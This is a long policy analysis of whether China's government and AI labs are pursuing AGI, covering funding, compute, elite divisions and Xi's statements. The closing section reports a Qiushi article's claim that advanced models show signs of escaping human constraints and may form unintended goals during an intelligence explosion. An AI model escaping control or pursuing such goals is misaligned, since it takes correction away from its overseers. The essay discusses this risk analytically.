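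*China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the plan's drafters probably don't understand what AGI means, because they gave it less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. A short mention is poor evidence of ignorance, but it suggests that AGI was a low priority in a plan that otherwise discusses AI at length. In DigiChina's collection of essays on the plan, Johanna Costigan calls official signals about AGI "tellingly sparse" but thinks it equally telling that they exist at all.

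### The case that Beijing isn't racing

In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between two invented characters, a Believer who thinks China is racing to build AGI and a Skeptic who doesn't. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government.

The Skeptic's best evidence is how officials spent money. The AI "megaproject" that China added to its list in 2017 spent only about $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects. After the Politburo's 2023 statement, the industry ministry made *tongyong rengong zhineng* a focus of a funding round, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The ministry's projects were to set up data centers with 1,024 graphics chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced AGI initiatives of their own, but the details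 were mostly about uses such as healthcare, city management and self-driving cars.

The Believer replies that DeepSeek changed the government's attitude. Within weeks of the company's success in January 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. The Skeptic points out that hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi. The meeting with Li was about the government's annual work report, and the final report promoted AI Plus and AI-enabled phones, which suggests that Liang didn't persuade anyone to pursue AGI, if he argued for it at all.

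Skeptics, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, also say that the race story comes mainly from the West. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, from September 2025, calls the story "powerful, yet misleading." Some well-known American versions never claimed that China had started racing. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, warned of what China could do "once the CCP wakes up to AGI." OpenAI has said that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030." The date presumably comes from the 2017 plan, but China could reach the plan's 2030 goal without building AGI.

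This evidence makes a large, open government project very unlikely. It can't rule out a secret one, but a secret project on the American scale would need large numbers of the chips that Chinese companies already struggle to get.

### What DeepSeek's founder told investors

Chinese companies are much more open about wanting AGI. The most detailed statement is a leaked transcript of a meeting on May 20, 2026, where Liang spoke to potential investors in DeepSeek for almost four hours. The transcript went viral in China that July.

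The remarks in the transcript are probably genuine. An institution that invested in DeepSeek vouched for them to 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (roughly, "What did Liang Wenfeng say in a closed meeting of 3 hours and 44 minutes?"). DeepSeek then suspended a second funding round, partly because the online reports had frustrated Liang, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). But DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is real, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026). Huxiu, which published the text, warned that speech recognition software had produced it and AI had tidied it, that it doesn't show who is speaking, and that names and numbers may be wrong. Bloomberg had separately reported that Liang promised investors he would pursue AGI.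 His commitment to AGI is therefore better established than any single number in the transcript.

Liang described progress toward AGI as a staircase. The step for 2025 was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and the step for 2026 was agents. The next step is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its developers finish training it. Liang thinks such a model could do everything people can, including research and building its own successor. He called this point a "singularity." The last step is robots that do housework and look after the elderly.

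Liang treats DeepSeek's products as by-products of this work. The company won't pursue video generation because he considers it a distraction from the main line of research, and at one point the company didn't want to keep its consumer users.

Yet Liang didn't talk as if he were racing for a decisive lead. He told investors that AI was so big that any company that tried to keep the profits to itself would be left behind. He hoped DeepSeek would be one of many giant AI companies, and he planned to publish even its strongest models, which would make little sense if he thought the first lab to reach AGI would dominate all the others. He expected China's role to be producing the most AI at the lowest price.

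ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the meeting. It also suggests that a company that is behind has an interest in believing the race is far from over.

### Other labs and self-improvement

Other Chinese companies besides DeepSeek are pursuing AGI. Yang Zhilin, the chief executive of Moonshot, has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years." At a Beijing conference in January 2026, he said that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilization, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, makes a more commercial argument. He expects AGI to do more than 80 percent of what people can do, and since wages make up half of the world's GDP, he thinks it would create the world's largest industry.

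Some executives have been less enthusiastic. Baidu's Robin Li said that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. Kai-Fu Lee's company, 01.AI, has retreated from building its own foundation models, the large general models that companies build their products on.

Chinese labs are also using AI to build AI. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers see as purely commercial, announced in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, reported in September 2025 that its system had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. The system also recorded how its agents used tools and fed those records back into training.

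Qian points out that neither organization called this recursive self-improvement. The Shanghai institute presented its research as a contribution to AI Plus. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, because automating code and research is useful whatever a lab believes about AGI. Americans who search Chinese statements for the phrase "recursive self-improvement" will miss some of the work that matters most. But the work doesn't prove that the labs expect AGI, since any software company would like to write code faster.

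Some Chinese companies use the phrase "artificial general intelligence." Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese labs have talked on earnings calls about trying to achieve recursive self-improvement. These calls are for investors, so the labs may exaggerate how close they are.

### Money and computing power

Chinese labs have far less money and computing power than American ones. The first three rows of this table come from ChinaTalk's debate, and the last comes from Liang's remarks as 李 and 温 reported them.

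| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Alibaba: $17.5 billion a year for AI and cloud computing, planned for three years from 2025 | Amazon: $77.8 billion in 2024; Microsoft: $75.6 billion; Google: $52.6 billion |
| Funding programs announced in January 2025 | Bank of China: $28 billion a year for five years | Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture: an intended $100 billion a year |
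| Startup valuations, early 2025 | $3.3 billion at most, except for DeepSeek (between $1 billion and $10 billion) | OpenAI: $300 billion; Anthropic: $61.5 billion |
| Size of the largest models, May 2026 | Tens of billions of active parameters | About 800 billion active parameters |

The American spending figures include things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But the Bank of China's money is also for robots, biomanufacturing and new materials, while Stargate's is for computing power. Active parameters are the part of a model used at any one moment, and they largely determine how much computing power the model needs.

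Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated in January 2026 that the United States had roughly 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. Lin added that American labs put much of their computing power into research on next-generation models, while Chinese labs used most of theirs to serve customers.

Liang's figures are similar. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, a twentieth of what its American rivals had, and was 12 to 18 months behind them, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) (roughly, "Highlights from Liang Wenfeng's 30,000-character funding meeting"). That lag is longer than most outside estimates, and a founder raising money for chips has a reason to stress the shortage. Liang said that training a model as large as the biggest in the world would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, not counting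 any for research, and that even 50 billion yuan wouldn't be enough.

ChinaTalk's Skeptic argued that China was short of belief in AGI, not chips. The country had added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they were scattered among small data centers that often stood partly idle. Liang blamed a shortage of chips. He believed larger models would work better, and said DeepSeek chose the size of its models based on what it could afford. Both could be right, since Liang was talking about only one company. China may have had enough chips for an AGI project without anyone gathering them in one place.

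ChinaTalk said in 2025 that it might change its mind if the government or major investors began to concentrate resources radically and changed their tone. Some of this has happened. The Five-Year Plan mentions AGI, and the Party journal Qiushi has published a warning about an intelligence explosion. By June 2026 DeepSeek had raised about $7 billion at a valuation of roughly $50 billion, and its new investors included the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. The plan also proposes to explore building very large computing clusters.

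But resources are still spread across many companies. Liang complained that too many Chinese companies were building foundation models and that this wasted resources. Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its latest AI chips, fewer than it sold to the big internet companies. If Beijing had chosen DeepSeek to lead a national AGI project, it would presumably have given DeepSeek priority. Liang also told investors that if DeepSeek failed, the government wouldn't give it "a cent", though ChinaTalk thinks he mainly meant to reassure them about the company's finances.

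DeepSeek relied on Liang's own wealth until the spring of 2026, when alarm about Mythos, an American model, helped prompt it to seek outside money, according to Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising*.

### AGI with a body

Chinese scientists were working on AGI before most of these companies existed. In September 2020 Zhu Song-chun, who had taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The institute's brochure lists the official support it has received since. In 2023 the institute set up a national key laboratory with Peking University, and the education ministry backed an AGI training program that Zhu started. In 2024 the institute unveiled Tong Tong, a simulated little girl that it calls the world's first general intelligent person,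 and Beijing's city government mentioned her in its annual work report.

Zhu's institute is good evidence that the Chinese state has supported AGI research, and ChatGPT can't have prompted that support. But Tong Tong is very different from the giant language models that American labs hope will lead to AGI. Zhu regards natural abilities such as emotion and language as the true embodiment of human intelligence, and the institute wants AI to learn values from people in the physical world.

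Qian finds that many Chinese researchers expect AGI to come through robots. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, describes a process in which developers first build a brain that understands language, images and the physical world, then give it hands and feet. The robot decides what to do using a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will respond. It learns from what happens and repeats the loop with the improved model.

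The argument for this approach is that text contains only what people have already written down, while the physical world can always provide something new. Wu thinks AI can't keep improving itself on a fixed stock of data. Local governments have paid for robot "boot camps," where hundreds of robots practice real tasks and record the results. The same idea appears in 中国信息通信研究院's *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2026) (roughly, "Research report on the development of the AI industry"), a state think tank report that describes models as beginning to improve themselves through interaction with the real world.

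This loop would be much slower than the American version, in which AI writes the code for better AI. A robot has to wait for a cup to fall, while software can run thousands of experiments at once.

Not everyone in China agrees. Liang considers world models irrelevant to higher intelligence and expects AI to solve robotics after it has learned to improve itself. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, also says AI must be able to complete long tasks before it can enter the physical world. Several of Qian's examples are ambiguous on this point. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory both make robots the last stage of AGI development, so most of the progress would come before robots. American labs such as Google DeepMind are building world models too.

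Qian suggests that each country imagines the kind of AGI that suits its resources. America has plenty of chips and expects AGI to come from software. China is short of chips but has factories and a large robotics industry, and a slower route would give it time to improve its chips. If Qian is right, each country may fail to recognize what the other is building.

This theory explains the idea's popularity in China better than its origin. Zhang Bo pioneered research on embodied AI in China in the 1980s, decades before the chip controls. DeepSeek also fits the theory poorly, since it is as short of chips as anyone and responded by making its models more efficient.

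These scientists have some access to China's leaders. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi. Zheng thinks AGI must be able to cope with physical surroundings and people, not only process data. Qian also sees the scientists' influence in the Five-Year Plan's list of multimodal, agentic, embodied and swarm intelligence. But part of that list goes back at least to the 2017 plan, where Pan Yunhe's five fields included swarm intelligence and cross-media intelligence, which is close to what people now call multimodal AI.

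The government has other reasons to want robots. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, expected planners to bet heavily on robots, humanoids and brain-computer interfaces. Qian thinks officials who support embodied AI are mostly worried about a shrinking workforce. Gong Ke, who heads an institute that studies China's AI strategy, says getting AI to everyone matters more to China than chasing AGI. Qian calls the government "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled," where "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is near and will change nearly everything.

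### How expert opinion has changed

Through 2025 most specialists seem to have sided with the skeptics. In December of that year Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, still thanked God that China didn't seem very AGI-pilled. By September 2026 Thompson found this certainty weakening, citing Liang's remarks and a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which would direct its own improvement without human help. The Five-Year Plan had already made Qian doubt the skeptics' view.

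Opinion has moved further on the labs than on the government, though even on the labs, Chorzempa told Thompson that he was "an outlier" in believing that Chinese companies were more serious about AGI and self-improvement than most people thought. Sheehan told Thompson that AI had become "far and away the technology" China's leaders "care the most about," whereas ChinaTalk had described it in early 2025 as one priority among many. But Sheehan doesn't think the leaders see AGI as the destination. He said people in America immediately ask whether each new result means AGI is close, while China's leaders judge new evidence without assuming that conclusion.

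Some of the evidence that changed minds in 2026 predated ChinaTalk's debate. Liang had already said "Our destination is AGI," and Yang Zhilin and Tang Jie had said much the same. The Skeptic didn't deny their ambition, but replied that "ambition alone doesn't sway investors." That reply is much weaker now that DeepSeek has raised $7 billion.

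## Is the Chinese leadership divided over AI?

China's top leaders hardly ever speak off script, whereas founders like Liang tell investors what they want from AI, and their remarks sometimes leak. The claim that one camp of leaders wants dominance and another is wary therefore rests on indirect evidence: speeches, official summaries of meetings, ministry documents, and articles by advisers. This evidence shows disagreement among scientists and between ministries, but no clear sign of it inside the Politburo.

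### How do outsiders detect disagreement?

Party rules let members argue before the leadership decides, then oblige them to support the decision in public. The Politburo releases only summaries of its meetings, which don't record who objected to what. According to Lawfare, once Beijing decides that a technology matters strategically, it pushes local governments, banks, companies and research institutes in the same direction. An official with doubts therefore has good reason to keep quiet. David Cowhig, a retired State Department officer, calls the leadership opaque in *2026: AI on CPC Politburo* (2026) and warns that "many people who will tell you about it don't really know."

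The Politburo's study sessions get the most attention from outside analysts. They take place roughly every six weeks, and each covers one subject. An expert lectures for most of two hours, and then Xi gives a speech. According to an anonymous writer for ChinaTalk, Party officials work with the lecturer on the text beforehand, and there can be three dress rehearsals. One professor said it took over three months to prepare for a session in 2013.

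Sessions like these usually broadcast the leader's settled views, so the absence of visible dissent at one of them is very weak evidence of agreement. But DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), in introducing the first session on AI, listed "forging consensus among the central leadership" among the purposes of such meetings, which suggests that the leaders don't always start out agreeing.

He Weidong, a Politburo member and one of China's top generals, was missing from the video of the April 2025 session on AI. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, took this as another sign that he was in trouble. The Party did expel him that October, but his absence had nothing to do with AI policy.

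Clues about policy are harder to interpret, partly because translations differ. In CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of the official summary, Xi wants China to "win superiority" in AI. Sinocism translates the same phrase as "gain the advantage." The first sounds like a bid for dominance and the second like ordinary competition, so readers who rely on English texts could mistake a translator's choice for a leader's position.

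The choice of lecturer is just as ambiguous. Helen Toner of CSET, writing in a DigiChina forum on the April 2025 session, thought that picking Zheng Nanning, an older specialist in computer vision, showed little interest in language models or AGI. ChinaTalk pointed out that Zheng and the 2018 lecturer, Gao Wen, had both spoken or written about AI's risks. Qian counts Zheng among the scientists who expect AGI to need a physical body. All three descriptions of Zheng are accurate, and nobody outside the Party knows which one explains his invitation.

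Other analysts trace leaders' phrases back to their advisers. At the same session, Xi called AI a potential "international public good." Scott Singer connected the phrase to a 2024 statement on AI safety that Chinese and Western scientists wrote in Venice. ChinaTalk found this plausible, since the State Council adviser Xue Lan was one of those scientists. But the scientists had meant that safety was a public good, whereas Xi was talking about the benefits of AI for poorer countries, so even if the phrase came from them, he used it to make a different point.

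Advisers' articles are the easiest evidence to find. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that Chinese experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message they have been given, but have considerable freedom when the leadership has no settled opinion. If that is right, the open argument among Chinese scientists about catastrophic risk suggests that the leadership had not made up its mind. Some of these scientists may talk about safety mainly to join an international club of far-sighted scientists. Logogram doubts that they are trying to fool foreigners, because most of the speeches it cites were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences.

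### The Economist's account of a split

The best-known report of two camps is The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?*, from August 2024. It described an elite "split over artificial intelligence" between accelerationists, who wanted faster development, and "doomers," who feared that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity.

The Economist named two accelerationists. Zhu Song-chun, who runs the Beijing institute for AGI, had compared AI's importance to that of the Mao-era program to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. Yin Hejun, the science minister, had written that development was China's greatest source of security.

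It named four people who were worried about AI. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, had said that AI was a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons. Xue Lan and former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin also thought AI might threaten the human race. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences believed that AGI would eventually see people the way people see ants.

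The Economist found similar divisions in the government. The industry ministry had told researchers to test models for threats to humans. The science ministry and the economic planners wanted faster development, and most security officials thought falling behind America was the bigger danger. A national AI law due in 2024 had dropped off the government's agenda, and The Economist blamed these disagreements. In July the official in charge of drafting the law warned against putting either safety or expediency first.

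The Economist expected Xi to decide the matter, and thought he was taking the doomers seriously. In June 2024 he sent Yao a letter praising his work on AI. In July the report of a major Party meeting listed AI among dangers such as biohazards and natural disasters. A study guide for Party officials, which Xi reportedly edited, described AI as determining "the fate of all mankind" and called for regulation before harm occurs.

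This is good evidence that people near the leadership were arguing about AI, but weak evidence that the leadership itself was split into camps. Yin was the only one of the six who held a ministerial post, and none of them belonged to the Politburo. Yin was repeating an old Party slogan, much like the one Zhou Hui used to explain AI Plus, so his article may only show that he knew the official line. Yao has trained many of China's best computer scientists, which is enough to explain the letter of praise. Singer and Sheehan's theory explains the law's delay without any camps, because China in 2024 was behind in AI and had a weak economy.

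The same month, the Carnegie Endowment reported more cautiously that concern about safety had begun among elite scientists and appeared to be "gaining some traction" with top policymakers, though it was still unclear what exactly worried them. The Economist's list of names fits this account better than it fits an even split in the leadership.

The Economist thought the July report might lead to new restrictions on AI research. By the following spring, ChinaTalk could find few results except the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it suspected was mostly for talking to foreigners. The Carnegie Endowment was more hopeful, and thought the scientists behind the association might be influencing Xi.

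By May 2025 The Economist placed the divide between entrepreneurs like Liang, who want AGI, and a government that wants useful applications. Its article *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race* also counts at least a dozen prominent researchers and officials who doubted that language models could really reason. The vice-premier responsible for science had said in January that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition." Few leaders of that rank have sounded so wary in public, but the vice-premier was stating China's position rather than dissenting from it.

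### What has Xi said about AI?

Xi's statements are the best test of the claim because everyone else's influence depends on him. The table compares the summaries of the two Politburo sessions on AI with the *Full text* of Xi's speech (2026) to the World AI Conference.

| | October 2018 | April 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Join the "front ranks" in theory and take the "high ground" in core technologies | "Win superiority" or "gain the advantage," depending on the translator | AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" |
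| Self-reliance | Keep core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" | Master advanced chips and basic software | Not mentioned |
| Control | Prevent risks and keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" that require monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses | Keep AI "always under human control" and "forestall loss of control" |

The first two rows probably changed in 2026 because Xi was speaking to foreign guests, many from countries that China wants as customers. A call for Chinese superiority would have undermined the invitation. Three months later his government proposed its new limits on AI exports.

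The leadership has put growing emphasis on control. In 2018 Xi's remarks on risk came at the end of a long passage about schools, hospitals and public services. In 2025 they filled a paragraph, and Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a safety organization in Beijing, noted that the leadership had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented."

Xi went further in his 2026 speech. In another DigiChina forum, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) said it was the first time Xi was known to have mentioned losing control of AI in particular. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, linked the change to China's progress, saying that Chinese officials had treated the safety of the models themselves as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and took it more seriously as those models approached the frontier.

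Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, suspected that Xi was only trying to manage foreign opinion. He compared the speech to Xi's 2017 address at the World Economic Forum, which presented China as a defender of open trade. China later used trade to punish several of its neighbors. But Xi had raised the danger of losing control of new technologies at a Politburo session that January, so he didn't invent the idea for the conference. Arcesati was unsure what Xi meant by losing control. He might fear AI systems that pursue goals of their own, as many Western safety researchers do, or he might want to preserve human judgment and power more generally.

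Xi has asked for faster development on each of these occasions. In the 2026 speech he compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability." When he visited Washington that September, he repeated that people must control AI, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on its risks. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government agreed to slow down. Earlier that month, Rao (2026) had described the same alarm about AI and refusal to slow down in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

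Readers of the April 2025 summary drew different conclusions about what Xi wanted. Paul Triolo concluded that it was "game on for AI supremacy." Kristy Loke thought Xi planned to compete through adoption, with a measured role for the government, and Singer was struck by the strength of the warning about risk. If three officials had made those points separately, analysts might well have sorted the officials into three camps.

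Other top leaders' views on AI are hard to tell apart from Xi's. Premier Li Qiang opened the same conference in July 2025. According to Geopolitechs, Li cited Xi's view that AI was on the verge of explosive growth, then proposed the international organization whose creation Xi welcomed a year later.

### Who are the Chinese skeptics?

*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collects doubts about AI from Chinese academics, executives, journalists and officials. Most of these doubts have little to do with catastrophic risk.

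| Objection | From advisers, academics and executives | From people in office |
|---|---|---|
| Waste | Pan Helin, an economist who advises the industry ministry, and Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences expect provinces to build too much | Xi, and unnamed officials who warned of "disorderly competition" over AI Plus |
| Hype | Mei Hong of Peking University says people exaggerate isolated successes; Zhu Song-chun calls the field chaotic beneath the surface | Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, says large models are still far from being real production tools |
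| Jobs and growth | Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences says the benefits of new technology don't trickle down to employment; Wu Xiaoying of Peking University says AI investment hasn't raised productivity across the economy | None |
| Safety | Yao warns of existential risk; Zeng fears AI that is smarter than people | The Ministry of State Security warns that "poisoned data" could mislead the public |

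The people in office complained about waste, exaggeration and bad information, while the warnings about human extinction and mass unemployment came from people who can only advise. Some of those advisers have access to top officials. Tan, for example, lectured the standing committee of China's legislature on AI in 2018, and DigiChina published the lecture as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

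People who complain about waste in China's AI industry may still want China to dominate AI. Someone who objects to every province building its own data center, for example, may want the money to go to China's best labs instead. Robin Li of Baidu called it a tremendous waste for so many companies to build foundation models, but Baidu was building one itself and would have gained if its rivals had stopped.

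Zhu is on both lists, as an accelerationist in The Economist and a skeptic in Fu's survey. His views are consistent, since he wants China to build AGI but thinks language models are the wrong way to do it. In a 2025 speech he warned that if China merely followed the American path of computing power, algorithms and deployment, "we will always remain followers." Sorting people by how fast they want AI to advance hides disagreements like this one over the technical approach.

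Fu calls skepticism about large models the "prevailing consensus" among Chinese experts, but the survey behind that claim dates from March 2023, before the first Chinese chatbot came out. Fu acknowledges in a note that some of the experts may have changed their minds. Fu was also looking for skeptics, so the article can't show how common they are. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on AI risk, gathers Chinese statements of concern in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which likewise can't show how common such concern is.

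The most powerful skeptic Fu cites is Xi. At a conference on cities in July 2025, Xi complained that local officials kept proposing the same projects, such as AI, computing power and electric cars, and asked whether all provinces should pursue them. Yet in April he had told the Politburo to seek an advantage in AI, and in August the State Council sent AI Plus to every province. These positions are compatible if he wants the whole country to use AI but only some places to build the industry.

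### Camps, ministries or mixed aims?

Much of what looks like a split among leaders could be disagreement between ministries with different jobs. Lee says the Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration care more about control, while the planning agency and the industry ministry care more about speed. Lee uses "control" mainly to mean the Party's hold over information, data and social order. The scientists who worry about AI escaping human control are a smaller group with much less authority.

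Lee's account differs sharply from The Economist's. In 2024 the industry ministry was the one urging caution, and two years later it favors speed. Security officials moved the other way, from fearing that China would fall behind to guarding against what AI might do to the Party. The science ministry, which The Economist put among the accelerationists, helped write the research ethics review rules that Lee cites in describing the cautious scientists. Only the planning agency has the same position in both accounts, though one of its vice ministers, Zhou Haibing, told reporters in June 2026 that China would "strengthen prevention" of AI risks.

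Some of these institutions may have changed their minds. More likely they do several things at once, and each author noticed the part relevant to their own question. The industry ministry promotes AI in factories and also helped issue the rules for labeling AI-generated content. The security ministry can want China both to catch up with America and to keep fabricated videos of its leaders off the internet. In his September essay on AI risks, Chen Yixin calls for stronger Party leadership and more Chinese technology, but Lee points out that he doesn't ask anyone to slow down.

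Rivalry between ministries could also explain why leaders' warnings lead to so little action. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* argues that leaders can agree to cooperate on AI and still achieve nothing if they lack agencies that can test models, set thresholds and carry out the agreement. China may have a similar problem at home. The Party called for AI safety supervision in 2024, but nobody set up an institution to do it, and the cause may have been a gap in responsibility between ministries rather than a hidden faction in favor of speed.

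The ministries' conflict between speed and control comes from leaders who want both. An analyst from MERICS, writing in CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, calls the relationship between security and development "at once reinforcing and competing." Homegrown chips serve both aims, since they protect China from American sanctions and support its industry. A strict rule about what chatbots may say serves security at the expense of development. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* finds the same conflict between Xi's wish for quick progress and the Party's habit of overregulating.

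Singer and Sheehan argue that China's AI policy changes with its leaders' circumstances, as it should if the same leaders are balancing two aims. If rival camps controlled the policy, it should change direction when particular people rise or fall. Xi was in power for both the crackdown of 2020 and the softer rules of 2023, and the economy and ChatGPT explain the softening well. The Party did replace much of the Politburo in October 2022, just before the rules softened, which could be evidence of rival camps. But that turnover strengthened Xi's position, so it made a contest between camps less likely afterwards.

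Most likely, Xi and his colleagues want both speed and control, they leave ministries to fight over the balance, and scientists argue more freely about catastrophe and how to reach AGI. The evidence about the ministries and scientists is fairly strong because they publish what they think. The evidence about the Politburo is weaker, since a well-hidden split would leave the same public record as no split. The November 2026 warning about an intelligence explosion in the Party journal Qiushi doesn't settle whether the Politburo is divided. As jacquesthibs (2026) writes in *Trump on superintelligence*, some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view. A Politburo member openly departing from Xi's wording would be much better evidence of a split.

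Even if there are two camps, neither The Economist nor Fu reports that any of the people they describe as worried fears beating the United States. Yao fears the technology itself, whoever builds it, and Pan fears that data centers will sit idle.

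## Why would anyone in Beijing fear winning an AI race?

A Chinese leader would fear winning only if they believed China would be worse off ahead of the United States than level with it or behind. This is different from fearing the race, because someone can dislike its cost or haste and still want to finish first. It is also different from fearing AI, which could be dangerous whoever leads.

Someone in Beijing could plausibly fear winning an AI race for five reasons. A lead in AI might weaken the Party's control, produce machines that nobody can control, put millions of people out of work, provoke the United States, or exhaust China as the arms race exhausted the Soviet Union. A minister has expressed something close to the first fear, and a writer in the Party's main journal has expressed something close to the second.

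How much someone fears winning also depends on what they expect the winner to get. In the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, Kyle Chan, a specialist on China and AI, says Americans focus on AGI and on building something close to superintelligence. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled," meaning that they expect AGI but not artificial superintelligence. People who don't expect superintelligence have little reason to fear being the first to build it.

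### Losing the Party's control

The Party stays in power partly by controlling what people read and whether they can organize. AI lets almost anyone produce persuasive text and video cheaply. If China won, its people would presumably have the world's most capable AI and use it widely. The Party would have far more to supervise, and it might come to depend on companies that understood the technology better than its officials did.

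Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made the first half of this argument in an essay published on September 13, 2026, in a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration. Chen isn't on the Politburo. He wrote that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June, and that hostile forces were using fake video, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread political rumors and stir up conflict. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes him calling this "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security."

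This was the first of six risks in a list that the financial site JRJ published in Chinese. The table's last column is an inference about how a Chinese lead would affect each risk.

| Chen's risk | His examples | Likely effect of a Chinese lead |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Fake video, rumors, automated accounts | Unclear, because forgers can use anyone's models |
| Cyberattacks | Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Smaller risk, if China's defenses improved too |
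| Spying and leaks | Chinese users putting sensitive data into foreign AI products | Smaller risk, because fewer people would need foreign products |
| Technological monopoly | Trade blacklists, export controls, closed products | Smaller risk |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility for automated decisions | Perhaps a larger risk, if China used more AI |
| Warfare | AI in the American and Israeli war with Iran | Smaller risk |

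Most of this list is a case for catching up. Chen asks for more research on chips and software, faster legislation, and a platform for monitoring AI risks. In Cowhig's translation, he calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and wants China to use its ability to mobilize the whole nation. He fears AI, especially in foreign or hostile hands, but he doesn't suggest that China would be safer if it were behind.

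The strongest reason of this kind to fear winning would be that a Chinese company that won might become too powerful for the Party. The crackdown on Ant Group and Alibaba showed that Beijing takes corporate power seriously. But none of Chen's six risks is about a Chinese AI company.

In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke points out that Chen doesn't mention human extinction, which American AI researchers had spent the previous week discussing. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a commentary in the French journal Le Grand Continent, concludes that the Party worries mainly about its control of politics. That is a fair reading of Chen, but his job is to catch spies and protect the regime, so one would expect him to emphasize those dangers. Xi had already spoken in July about losing control of AI itself.

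### Losing human control

The second argument is that the winner might be the first to lose control of its AI. On this view, AI becomes harder to supervise as it becomes more capable. A system that improves itself could gain abilities faster than people can test them, and could develop goals its makers never intended. The leading country would build such systems first, and a close rival would give it a reason to skip tests.

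Part of this argument appeared on November 16, 2026, in Qiushi, the theoretical journal of the Party's Central Committee. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differed from what people expected and even threaten human survival. Party publications often use pseudonyms, and this name could be one, so the writer's rank is unclear.

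According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others object that it may be only the journal's opinion, and that it doesn't signal a change of policy or call for slower development. Some Chinese readers also understand *zhineng baofa*, the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion," more loosely as a burst of intelligence, which could just mean rapid progress. This ambiguity matters less because the same sentence goes on to mention unexpected goals and human survival.

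The rest of the article supports the objection. The warning takes up one sentence, after examples such as forged recordings of politicians and automated attacks on city water and power systems. Qing Yuan concludes that no country can contain these dangers alone and that the world needs common rules, then criticizes unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs. These positions were already Chinese foreign policy. The article also came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, so its purpose may have been partly diplomatic.

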